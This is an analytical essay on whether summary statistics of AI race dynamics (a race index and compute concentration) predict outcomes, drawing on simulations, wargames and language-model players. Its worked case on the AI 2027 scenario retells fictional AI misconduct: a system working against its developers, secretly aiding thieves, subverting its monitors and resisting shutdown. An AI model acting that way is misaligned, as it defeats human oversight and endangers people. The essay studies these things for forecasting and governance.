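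A serious loss can look small when measured in bits. In the three-developer race, if a lone racer is the leader one time in three, the count discards only 0.016 bits, although the chance of an agreement differs by 16 percentage points depending on whether the lone racer is the leader. A government deciding whether to push for talks would want to know about that difference, so it is better to report the spread of the committors alongside $L$. Sampling error also inflates the estimate of $L$. With 100 runs per state, even a perfect summary appears to lose about 0.007 bits, nearly half the true loss in this example.

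### Ions in water and winds in the stratosphere

Running hundreds of simulations from every state takes a lot of computation, so researchers have trained neural networks to estimate committors. Jung, Covino and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence discovers mechanisms of molecular self-organization in virtual experiments*, did this for a lithium ion and a chloride ion that pair up or separate in water. They described each configuration by the distance between the ions and 220 numbers for the arrangement of the water around them. They treated each simulation as the toss of a coin whose bias depends on the configuration, and trained the network to estimate that bias from the results. They then ran 500 new simulations from each of 763 configurations that the network hadn't seen, and the predicted and simulated probabilities agreed.

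The standard summary for this process, the distance between the ions, predicted the outcome well only when the ions were far apart. The distance-only formula failed close to the bound state, where the arrangement of the water determines the outcome. Adding three of the water variables made the formula accurate at every distance. A modeller who tests an AI race summary at only one value could easily miss this kind of failure.

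External conditions can also change which variables a summary needs. When Jung and colleagues applied the method to crystals of water and methane, the summary needed only the size of the growing crystal at low temperatures, but at higher temperatures it also needed the number of water cages of a particular shape. Temperature is a control parameter here. In an AI race, the equivalent would be chip supply, and the test would be repeated for tight and plentiful supply.

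*Learning forecasts of rare stratospheric transitions from short simulations* (Finkel, Webber and colleagues, 2021) uses a model with 75 variables to study the sudden breakdown of the winds around the North Pole. It defines a breakdown by the wind at an altitude of 30 km, but the wind near 20 km predicts breakdowns better. So the variable that defines an outcome need not be the best one for forecasting it. For instance, the number of signatures defines whether an AI agreement exists, but the developers' ability to check on one another might better predict whether they will sign.

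Finkel and his co-authors also calculated the expected lead time, which is how long the event will take to occur if it does occur. Adding this to the test for an AI race would be useful, because two states can both have a 50% chance of an accident, one within months and the other within years. They estimated both quantities from many short simulations instead of running each simulation to the end. This method would help if the race simulator is slow, but it assumes that the full current state is enough to predict what happens next, which may not hold if some variables are hidden.

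### Two policies with the same effect on H

Passing the committor test doesn't make a summary a reliable guide to policy. Suppose a regulator wants to lower $H$ in the running example from 0.266 to 0.256. It could move 5 percentage points of all compute from A to B, or 1.65 points from A to E. Moving an amount $\delta$ from developer $i$ to developer $j$ changes $H$ by

$$-2\delta\,(c_i - c_j - \delta),$$

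so a point taken from the leader lowers $H$ much more if it goes to the smallest developer than if it goes to the runner-up.

| | Before | 5 points from A to B | 1.65 points from A to E |
|---|---|---|---|
| $H$ | 0.266 | 0.256 | 0.256 |
| A's margin over B (points) | 15 | 5 | 13.4 |
| Time for B to reach A's present level (months) | 6.1 | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| $R$, weighted by compute | 0.689 | 0.669 | 0.684 |

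The transfer to B removes two-thirds of A's lead, while the transfer to E barely changes the contest at the top. Compute-weighted $R$ differs by only 0.015 between them, well within the error of any stance score. It is also unclear which transfer is safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a smaller lead leaves less room for precautions, whereas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* it shortens the leader's wait for its rival to catch up. Nobody could therefore forecast the effect of a policy defined only as "lower $H$ by 0.01".

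The effects of a policy need a separate test. The modeller takes a set of full states with the same summary, runs the simulations from each state with and without the policy, and plots the distribution of changes in the probability of an agreement. A narrow peak means the summary is enough to predict the policy's effect. If the policy raises the probability by 20 percentage points in half the states and lowers it by 20 in the rest, the average effect is zero, and the summary can't be used to tell which states are which. The races with a hasty leader and a moderate leader would be good states to include because they have the same $R$ and $H$.

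Measuring a policy's effect takes more runs than measuring a single outcome rate. With 100 runs each with and without the policy, the standard error of the effect is about 7 percentage points. An effect of 5 points is twice its standard error with about 800 runs per version. If both versions use the same random events and the paired outcomes have a correlation of 0.8, about 160 runs per version are enough.

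A policy can also change what the summary predicts without changing the summary's value. In the three-developer race, suppose a government guarantees the followers access to the leader's models, so that a racing leader adds only 0.1 to their chance of joining in, instead of 0.3. The same developers are racing immediately before and after the guarantee takes effect, but if the leader is the only racer, the chance of an agreement rises from 0.46 to 0.65. A forecaster who relied on 0.56, the old average for a count of one, would miss the improvement. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas. People change how they behave when the rules change, so relations fitted under the old rules may no longer hold. The guarantee also makes the three developers interchangeable, so the count now passes the committor test it failed before.

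### When the summary becomes a target

Once a government rewards or punishes developers based on a number, they have a reason to change that number in whatever way requires them to give up the least. This is the idea behind Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. If regulators ordered A to bring $H$ down to 0.256 and let it choose how, A would surely give 1.65 points to E, because it would give up a third as much compute as in the transfer to B and keep nearly all of its lead.

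A could also comply without giving anything up. If the law counted registered companies, A might split its compute between two subsidiaries with 20% each. $H$ would fall to 0.186 and the effective number of developers would rise from 3.8 to 5.4, but the same board would still control all of that compute. If the law counted ownership, A could sell chips to a leasing firm and rent them back. A race index that scores written commitments is even easier to game, because a developer can lower its score by publishing a new policy.

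To include this behaviour in a simulator, the modeller tells the simulated developers what the target is, lets them choose how to register, rent and announce things, and repeats the committor test. If $H$ passed before but the test now shows two peaks, targeting $H$ has made it unreliable as a summary. Counting compute by who ultimately controls it would deal with the subsidiaries, but not with the transfer to E, which is real. There, the regulator has to target the lead itself or accept that it will persist.

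### Forty-three games played by people

All these tests need simulated races, so their value depends on the simulator. A mathematical model can be run millions of times but contains only what its author put into it. A written scenario such as AI 2027 gives only one path to each of its endings. Games with human players are the obvious way to include behaviour that modellers did not think of.

The longest series of this kind uses *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. In the basic design, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn covers about two years. The teams choose up to two policy actions and divide their research effort without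 knowing what the others will do. A facilitator then decides what happens, partly by rolling dice. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 of the 43 included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

The preprint *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) lists recurring storylines. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from reaching the most advanced AI. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and players often defected from the agreements they made. No team delayed deploying the most advanced system over safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

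These findings are weaker evidence about probabilities than they seem. Even if all 43 games had reached the deployment decision independently, a record of no delays would be compatible with a true delay rate of up to about 7%. The rules also make some of the results more likely. The game sets victory conditions for each team, and after a treaty the facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it wants to defect, which invites players to consider cheating. The three facilitators who ran the games also designed the game and co-wrote the study. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence is their memory of what happened.

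The games also did not restart from saved positions, which the committor test requires. At roughly four and a half hours a game, 100 restarts from each of 50 states would take over 20,000 hours if each restart lasted as long as a full game. A much smaller experiment could still detect a large difference. If the race had a 10% chance of ending in an agreement with a hasty leader and a 90% chance with a moderate one, ten groups playing from each position would be enough to show it. Even forty groups per position would be too few to detect a difference as small as 46% against 62%.

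The games are good for finding variables that a summary leaves out. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that, in the late stages, one bloc surprisingly often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power and then stole the first one's secrets. Two races with the same $R$, $H$ and leader's margin could therefore have very different committors, depending on whether the runner-up can steal the leader's model. None of the five numbers suggested so far for a forecaster's summary measures the runner-up's ability to do this.

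### Language models as players

Language models can play far more races than people can and can restart from any position, but they don't play like people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compared seven models with the volunteers from Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, using the same game. The game lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each round. The winner's risk of losing everything grows with its share of Unsafe choices, up to a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%.

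The study compares 60 records of play from each model with 340 from people. A clustering algorithm grouped the records by their first five rounds into eleven common patterns, leaving out the 13% that fitted none. A statistical model then predicted a player's next choice from five inputs, and the last column of the table shows how heavily it relied on one of them, the rival's last move.

| Players | Unsafe choices | Patterns of play | Weight of the rival's last move |
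|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | All eleven | 48% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 52% of records fit no pattern | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | All records in two patterns | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 93% of records in two patterns | 51% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 95% of records in three patterns | 4% |

The three Gemini models chose Unsafe between 73% and 83% of the time. The average across all seven models is about 51%, close to the human figure, but only one model falls between a cautious group and a reckless group. GPT-5.4-nano matches people's average almost exactly but hardly reacts to its rival, which is what people react to most. Claude Opus 5 plays Unsafe almost always when the risk is low and almost never when it is high. Pham and colleagues explain that because both players do this, the rival's move only indicates the risk level, which makes Claude Opus 5 appear to react strongly to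 its rival.

Players this rigid would distort a committor test. If both sides nearly always make the same choice in the same position, restarts from that position end the same way and the committors cluster at 0 and 1. These two peaks would reflect the model's fixed choices, so a summary could fail the test even if it would work well for human decision-makers. A summary could also pass wrongly because it happens to include whatever the model reacts to. Five of the seven models are small and cheap, so stronger ones may behave differently, but a modeller would have to check that before using them.

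A difference between models could also be mistaken for a difference between companies. If Claude plays Anthropic and Gemini plays Google, then on these figures "Anthropic" would look far more cautious than "Google", whatever the two companies are like. Swapping the models between the companies and running the races again would show whether the difference comes from the models.

Instructions affect play at least as much as the choice of model does. Changing the prompt's one-sentence description of a company's executive from least to most willing to take risks shifted the rate of Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among the human volunteers, measured appetite for risk was almost uncorrelated with Unsafe play ($-0.015$). A modeller who describes a developer's stance in the prompt may therefore determine the result in advance.

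Applying the rules is another weak point. Pham and colleagues gave 685 questions about the game to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that isn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the next state of the game correctly only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17%. A separate program kept the score in their races, so these mistakes could affect the choices but not the state of the game. If a simulator also let a language model update the state, both could go wrong.

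A difference in behaviour between leading and trailing players is not enough to predict the effect of a policy. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano with no persona chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. With a risk-seeking persona, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. This doesn't show that a lead makes a risk-seeking developer take more risks, because an Unsafe move also carries a player further, so the players in front are often the ones who were already taking risks. To measure the effect of a lead, a modeller could save a position, swap the players' places and restart, which is much easier with simulated players than with real companies.

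Longer simulations may drift further from human behaviour. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the same briefings and menus of actions as groups of American students in four geopolitical exercises. The models picked the students' action 25% to 54% of the time in the opening round and 16% to 33% in the next. Part of that drop may come from the mix of exercises, because the one with the highest agreement, about a wildfire, had a single round. Agreement with one group of students is also a rough standard, since another group might have chosen differently. But a race simulation has to run for many rounds to reach an ending, and small early departures from human behaviour can accumulate.

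Policies are especially easy to misrepresent. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) argues that many interventions work by changing incentives, constraints or who sees what, and that a simulation made only of conversing agents may reduce them to an instruction in the prompt. An export control, for example, should remove chips from the simulated developers' accounts. If the prompt only tells them that chips are scarce, the result depends on how the model reacts to that sentence. Li and Tao also warn that the order in which agents act and the information they start with can dominate the outcome, so a committor test should repeat the restarts with different wordings and turn orders as well as different random numbers.

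Artificial players fitted to human data might be a useful compromise. Pham and colleagues re-estimated Fernández Domingos and Han's regression from the public data and got almost identical coefficients, so anyone could program players that follow it and run thousands of races. These players would all resemble an average volunteer with some randomness added. To reproduce the variety in the human data, the modeller would have to let the coefficients vary between players.

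Passing a test in one of these simulators validates the summary only for that simulator. For example, the two-number summary that is exact in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* leaves out enmity, which changes the probability of disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A summary that passes in several simulators with different assumptions deserves more trust, though the simulators may all omit the same thing, such as the theft of models. The real race will have only one ending to check the summary against, but many smaller events will happen along the way, such as a company delaying a release or rivals following when one of them pauses. Each quarter, a forecaster can use the summary to assign probabilities to such events, then score the forecasts against what happens.

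## A worked case: the endings of the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) is a convenient test case for $R$ and $H$ because it gives compute shares along the way and its ending, unlike that of the real race, is already known. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027 OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human, and the company's safety team has signs that Agent-4 is working against its developers. After a leak to the press in October, a committee of company leaders and government officials votes on what to do.

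In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which designs a successor that serves Agent-4's aims, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and rebuilds from safer models, and people stay in control, though possibly only a small group of them. The scenario's pace doesn't matter for this exercise, but the authors called 2027 the most likely year rather than their median, and in July 2025 they moved their median date for the first big milestone, a superhuman coder, a year and a half later.

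### Reading the compute shares

In August 2027, before the vote, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute, American companies including OpenBrain have 70%, and China has 10%. That leaves 50% for OpenBrain's American rivals and 20% for the rest of the world. OpenBrain gets its 20% in collaboration with a cloud provider, so the figure measures use rather than ownership.

In the slowdown ending, the President uses emergency powers in November to close the AI projects of the five leading American rivals and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of compute to 50%. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in the scenario's notes that OpenBrain doesn't get the full 70% because the other 20 percentage points are in small clusters, used for critical applications or otherwise too hard to gather and secure.

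The race ending gives no new shares. Since August, the White House has had a plan for the same consolidation, to use if America's lead is threatened. But the lead grows in this ending and the text never mentions anyone using the plan, so the calculation below carries the August shares forward.

The scenario gives only a total for the American rivals, so $H$ has to be a range. Before the vote, OpenBrain contributes $0.20^2 = 0.04$. The five rivals must have at least 30% between them, because they later sell that much. They contribute least if each has 6%, which gives 0.018. They contribute most if as few companies as possible hold the whole 50%. Assuming that no rival has more than OpenBrain, that means two companies with 20% and one with 10%, which gives 0.09.

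The scenario is slightly inconsistent about DeepCent's share of world compute: it is 10%, all of China's share, in the main text, but 7.5%, three-quarters of China's share, in the notes. The difference hardly matters, since DeepCent adds only 0.01 or 0.006 to $H$. No developer elsewhere appears in the story, so the remaining 20% is treated as belonging to many small users. If one organisation had all of it, every value of $H$ below would be 0.04 higher. The total is between 0.06 and 0.14 before the vote.

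After the consolidation, OpenBrain alone contributes 0.25 to $H$. The remaining 20 percentage points add almost nothing if they are split among many holders and 0.04 if one holder has them all, so $H$ is between 0.26 and 0.30.

### A rule for the stances

Knowing the ending can easily bias how a developer's stance is scored, so the rule has to be set before scoring. The scale is the one used for the three real companies in 2026: 0 for having stopped, 0.25 for slowing down alone, 0.5 for being ready to stop alone at a danger point, 0.75 for stopping only if rivals do, and 1 for having no condition for stopping. Scores are based on actions, including offers and refusals, but not on announcements. The low and high scores are the lowest and highest steps on the scale that fit those actions. If the text has nothing new about a developer, that developer's score doesn't change.

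Before the vote, OpenBrain scores 0.75 to 1. Its leaders show some interest in suspending Agent-4 but hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind. The company has also put very little into alignment, the work of making its systems pursue the intended aims. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, the 200 staff who know what its best models can do include 140 capability researchers and 10 alignment researchers.

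DeepCent also scores 0.75 to 1, and keeps that score throughout. China repeatedly looks for a mutual slowdown, which fits 0.75, but DeepCent never slows down while it waits, which fits 1. The American rivals get the same range because they lobby for rules to slow OpenBrain, and nothing suggests that any of them would stop alone.

After the vote in the race ending, China offers what the scenario calls unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, and OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" This ending scores 1 on the race index. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain gives up its best system while DeepCent rushes ahead, which fits a score of 0.25. But OpenBrain also keeps training new models and takes over its rivals' compute to protect its lead, so the upper end of the score range is 0.5.

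The slowdown ends in February 2028, when the President chooses to race hard rather than hold back or make a deal with China. This puts OpenBrain back at 0.75 to 1, so the table has a separate column for that month.

The weights in $R$ are shares of the compute that the developers in the race use. Before the consolidation, OpenBrain has 20 points, the five rivals have 30 between them and DeepCent has 10. Afterwards, OpenBrain and the five rivals together have 50 and DeepCent still has 10.

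| | August 2027 | Race ending, late 2027 | Slowdown ending, late 2027 | Slowdown ending, February 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's compute share | 20% | 20% (assumed) | 50% | 50% (assumed) |
| Other American compute | 50% | 50% (assumed) | 20% | 20% (assumed) |
| China's compute | 10% | 10% (assumed) | 10% | 10% (assumed) |
| $H$ | 0.06–0.14 | 0.06–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 | 0.26–0.30 |
| OpenBrain's stance | 0.75–1 | 1 | 0.25–0.5 | 0.75–1 |
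| $R$ | 0.75–1 | 0.83–1 | 0.33–0.58 | 0.75–1 |
| OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent | 2 months | 3 months | None | Small |

### Do R and H separate the endings?

By the end of 2027, the two endings have non-overlapping ranges for both $R$ and $H$. With equal weights for every developer, $R$ would be 0.79 to 1 in the race ending and 0.50 to 0.75 in the slowdown ending, so its ranges would still not overlap, but the gap between them would be only 0.04.

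However, $R$ and $H$ separate the two endings late. In October, after the committee has voted but before the President has moved any compute, $H$ is the same in both endings, while $R$ is between 0.58 and 0.83 in the slowdown ending and at least 0.83 in the race ending. OpenBrain's own stance separates the endings immediately, because it is at most 0.5 in the slowdown ending and 1 in the race ending.

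The transfer of compute accounts for 60% of the later fall in $R$, rather than anyone becoming more careful. Using the midpoint of each range, $R$ starts at 0.875. The decision to slow down lowers it to 0.71, and the consolidation then lowers it to 0.46, because a company that is now cautious has acquired the compute of five hasty ones. The consolidation also makes $R$ more sensitive to OpenBrain's behaviour, since OpenBrain now has five-sixths of the weight. When the President decides to race in February, $R$ therefore returns to where it was.

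By then $R$ no longer distinguishes the two endings, even though only one of the races ends in extinction. $H$ distinguishes them only because of a consolidation three months earlier.

An outside observer would have had even less evidence, because anyone scoring public statements would have given OpenBrain about the same stance in both endings. In the race ending, the company's official line is that it is adding safety measures. In the slowdown ending, the President and the chief executive announce that they are taking safety very seriously.

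### Could anyone have foretold the split?

A forecaster could not have known from $R$ and $H$ which ending would follow. The two endings share every word up to the vote, so any summary of the state before it, however long, has the same value in both. The committor at that point is a single probability, which a forecaster could have estimated well or badly.

The story also doesn't explain why the vote differs between the two endings. Two committee members would have to change their votes to turn 6–4 one way into 6–4 the other. The slowdown ending mentions public pressure and fear of misalignment, but both are equally present before the vote in the race ending.

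A forecaster could still have noticed that a decision was coming. In October the government gained some of the power to slow OpenBrain down by adding its own officials to the company's oversight committee. The August score described company leaders under a White House intent on winning, so it was a poor guide to how a new committee would vote during a public scandal. The right response would have been to widen OpenBrain's range before the vote. The compute scores needed a similar warning, because the government already had a consolidation plan. $H$ was likely either to stay near 0.1 or to jump to nearly 0.3, and an average of the two would have been a bad forecast.

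### Two ways for H to rise

Suppose OpenBrain had reached 50% by outbuilding its rivals, with DeepCent keeping 10% and the other five shrinking to 4% each. $H$ would be 0.268, inside the range for the slowdown ending. But the race would still have seven developers instead of two, and OpenBrain would probably be further ahead than before.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain loses its two-month lead. It spends October training a weaker model than the one it had in September, and DeepCent catches up by December, even though OpenBrain then has five times DeepCent's compute. $H$ rises by at least 80% while the lead disappears. In the race ending, the lead grows to three months and $H$ doesn't change. Anyone who took a rising $H$ to mean that the leader was pulling away would have been wrong about both endings.

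The catch-up formula based on compute shares does badly here too. It predicts that DeepCent would be about nine months behind with half of OpenBrain's compute, and about 21 months behind with a fifth. In the scenario, DeepCent is two months behind and then level. It gets close by stealing the weights of an earlier model, and draws level because OpenBrain steps back. The formula doesn't allow for either event. OpenBrain's American rivals together have five times as much compute as DeepCent, but the models they release in July 2027 only approach what OpenBrain had in January.

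The extra compute gives OpenBrain a chance to recover. By February 2028, OpenBrain's best model speeds up its AI research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent's. In this scenario, $H$ is therefore a better guide to who will be ahead in a few months than to who is ahead now.

Measuring $H$ by country would hide the consolidation. American companies have 70% and China 10% both before and after, so $H$ is about 0.50 each time. But the consolidation alarms China, which fears a permanent American lead, wants a mutual slowdown and considers war if it can't get one. From China's point of view, the change was in the ratio between the two largest projects, which rose from 2 to 5.

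The reverse problem arises inside China, where the share of compute devoted to DeepCent rises from almost 50% in mid-2026 to 75% in August 2027. *AI 2027* treats this centralisation as China's only advantage, but the increase adds only about 0.002 to the worldwide $H$.

### Two competitors a month behind

A later variant, written with the scenario's team, gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which are only a month behind it going into 2027. In the original, its nearest rivals are at least three months behind.

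The leader's margin reflects this change immediately, but $H$ might not. The variant gives no compute shares, but if the three companies had 20% each and DeepCent had 10%, $H$ would be 0.13, which is within the range already calculated for the original scenario. The companies may even rank differently by compute than by capability, since Elaris apparently has more compute than its competitors and still falls further behind.

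The margin also omits the number of close rivals. It would be one month whether OpenBrain had one close rival or two, but the plot depends on other systems being near the frontier. When the memo about Agent-4 leaks, Elaris and NeuroMorph merge, and the government has the merged company's AI and Agent-4 test each other for misalignment. The President then orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down and has most of OpenBrain's compute sold to Elaris. $H$ would rise both here and in the original slowdown, even though the company that was ahead in September gains compute in the original and loses it here. A count of the developers within, say, three months of the leader would be easy to report alongside the margin.

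Neither number would have helped anyone detect the theft. In October, Chinese hackers copy Agent-4, which secretly helps them, and OpenBrain doesn't notice. American officials later discover that DeepCent has a far better model than it had two months earlier. Until then, anyone measuring the margin would have put OpenBrain well ahead.

### The variable that was missing

The most useful variable to add would have been whether a trustworthy overseer can follow the leading system's reasoning. OpenBrain loses much of this ability in March 2027, when it lets its models reason in streams of numbers instead of English text. This happens seven months before the vote and need not change $R$ or $H$.

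In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain goes back to models that reason in readable English, but its new model speeds up AI research only 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. In the race ending, OpenBrain never goes back, and its next system subverts the tools supposed to monitor it. The two endings still differ in February 2028, even though OpenBrain's stance in the slowdown ending is again as hasty as before. People can no longer read its new system's reasoning, but an earlier model that they have reason to trust can still check it. That chain of checks might not hold, and AI 2027 itself says that the slowdown ending rests on optimistic technical assumptions.

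This variable resembles the distance between the frontier and the safety threshold in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where that distance was one of the two numbers that determined the firms' incentives. A summary of only stances and compute describes how developers compete, but not whether they can control what they build. Part of this variable is easy to observe, because outsiders can ask whether a company's best model reasons in text that people can read.

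The variable looks good partly because it was chosen with the endings already known, so this does not count as a successful test. Suppose that one of three stories ends badly and the other two end well. A yes-or-no variable set by a coin toss for each story has a one in four chance of separating the bad story from the other two, so about five out of twenty irrelevant variables would do so.

The stories aren't independent draws, so they can't be used to estimate how often a race like this would end well. The authors first wrote the race ending, which seemed most plausible to them, and then wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful course. The variant with closer competition changes several other things, including how hard Agent-4 resists a shutdown, how difficult alignment is and how competent the government is, so nobody can attribute its different course to the competition.

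The roughly 25 tabletop exercises that informed *AI 2027* might be better evidence, if anyone recorded how they ended. But even if all had started just before the vote, they would estimate the committor at only that position, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and the committor test needs dozens of positions.
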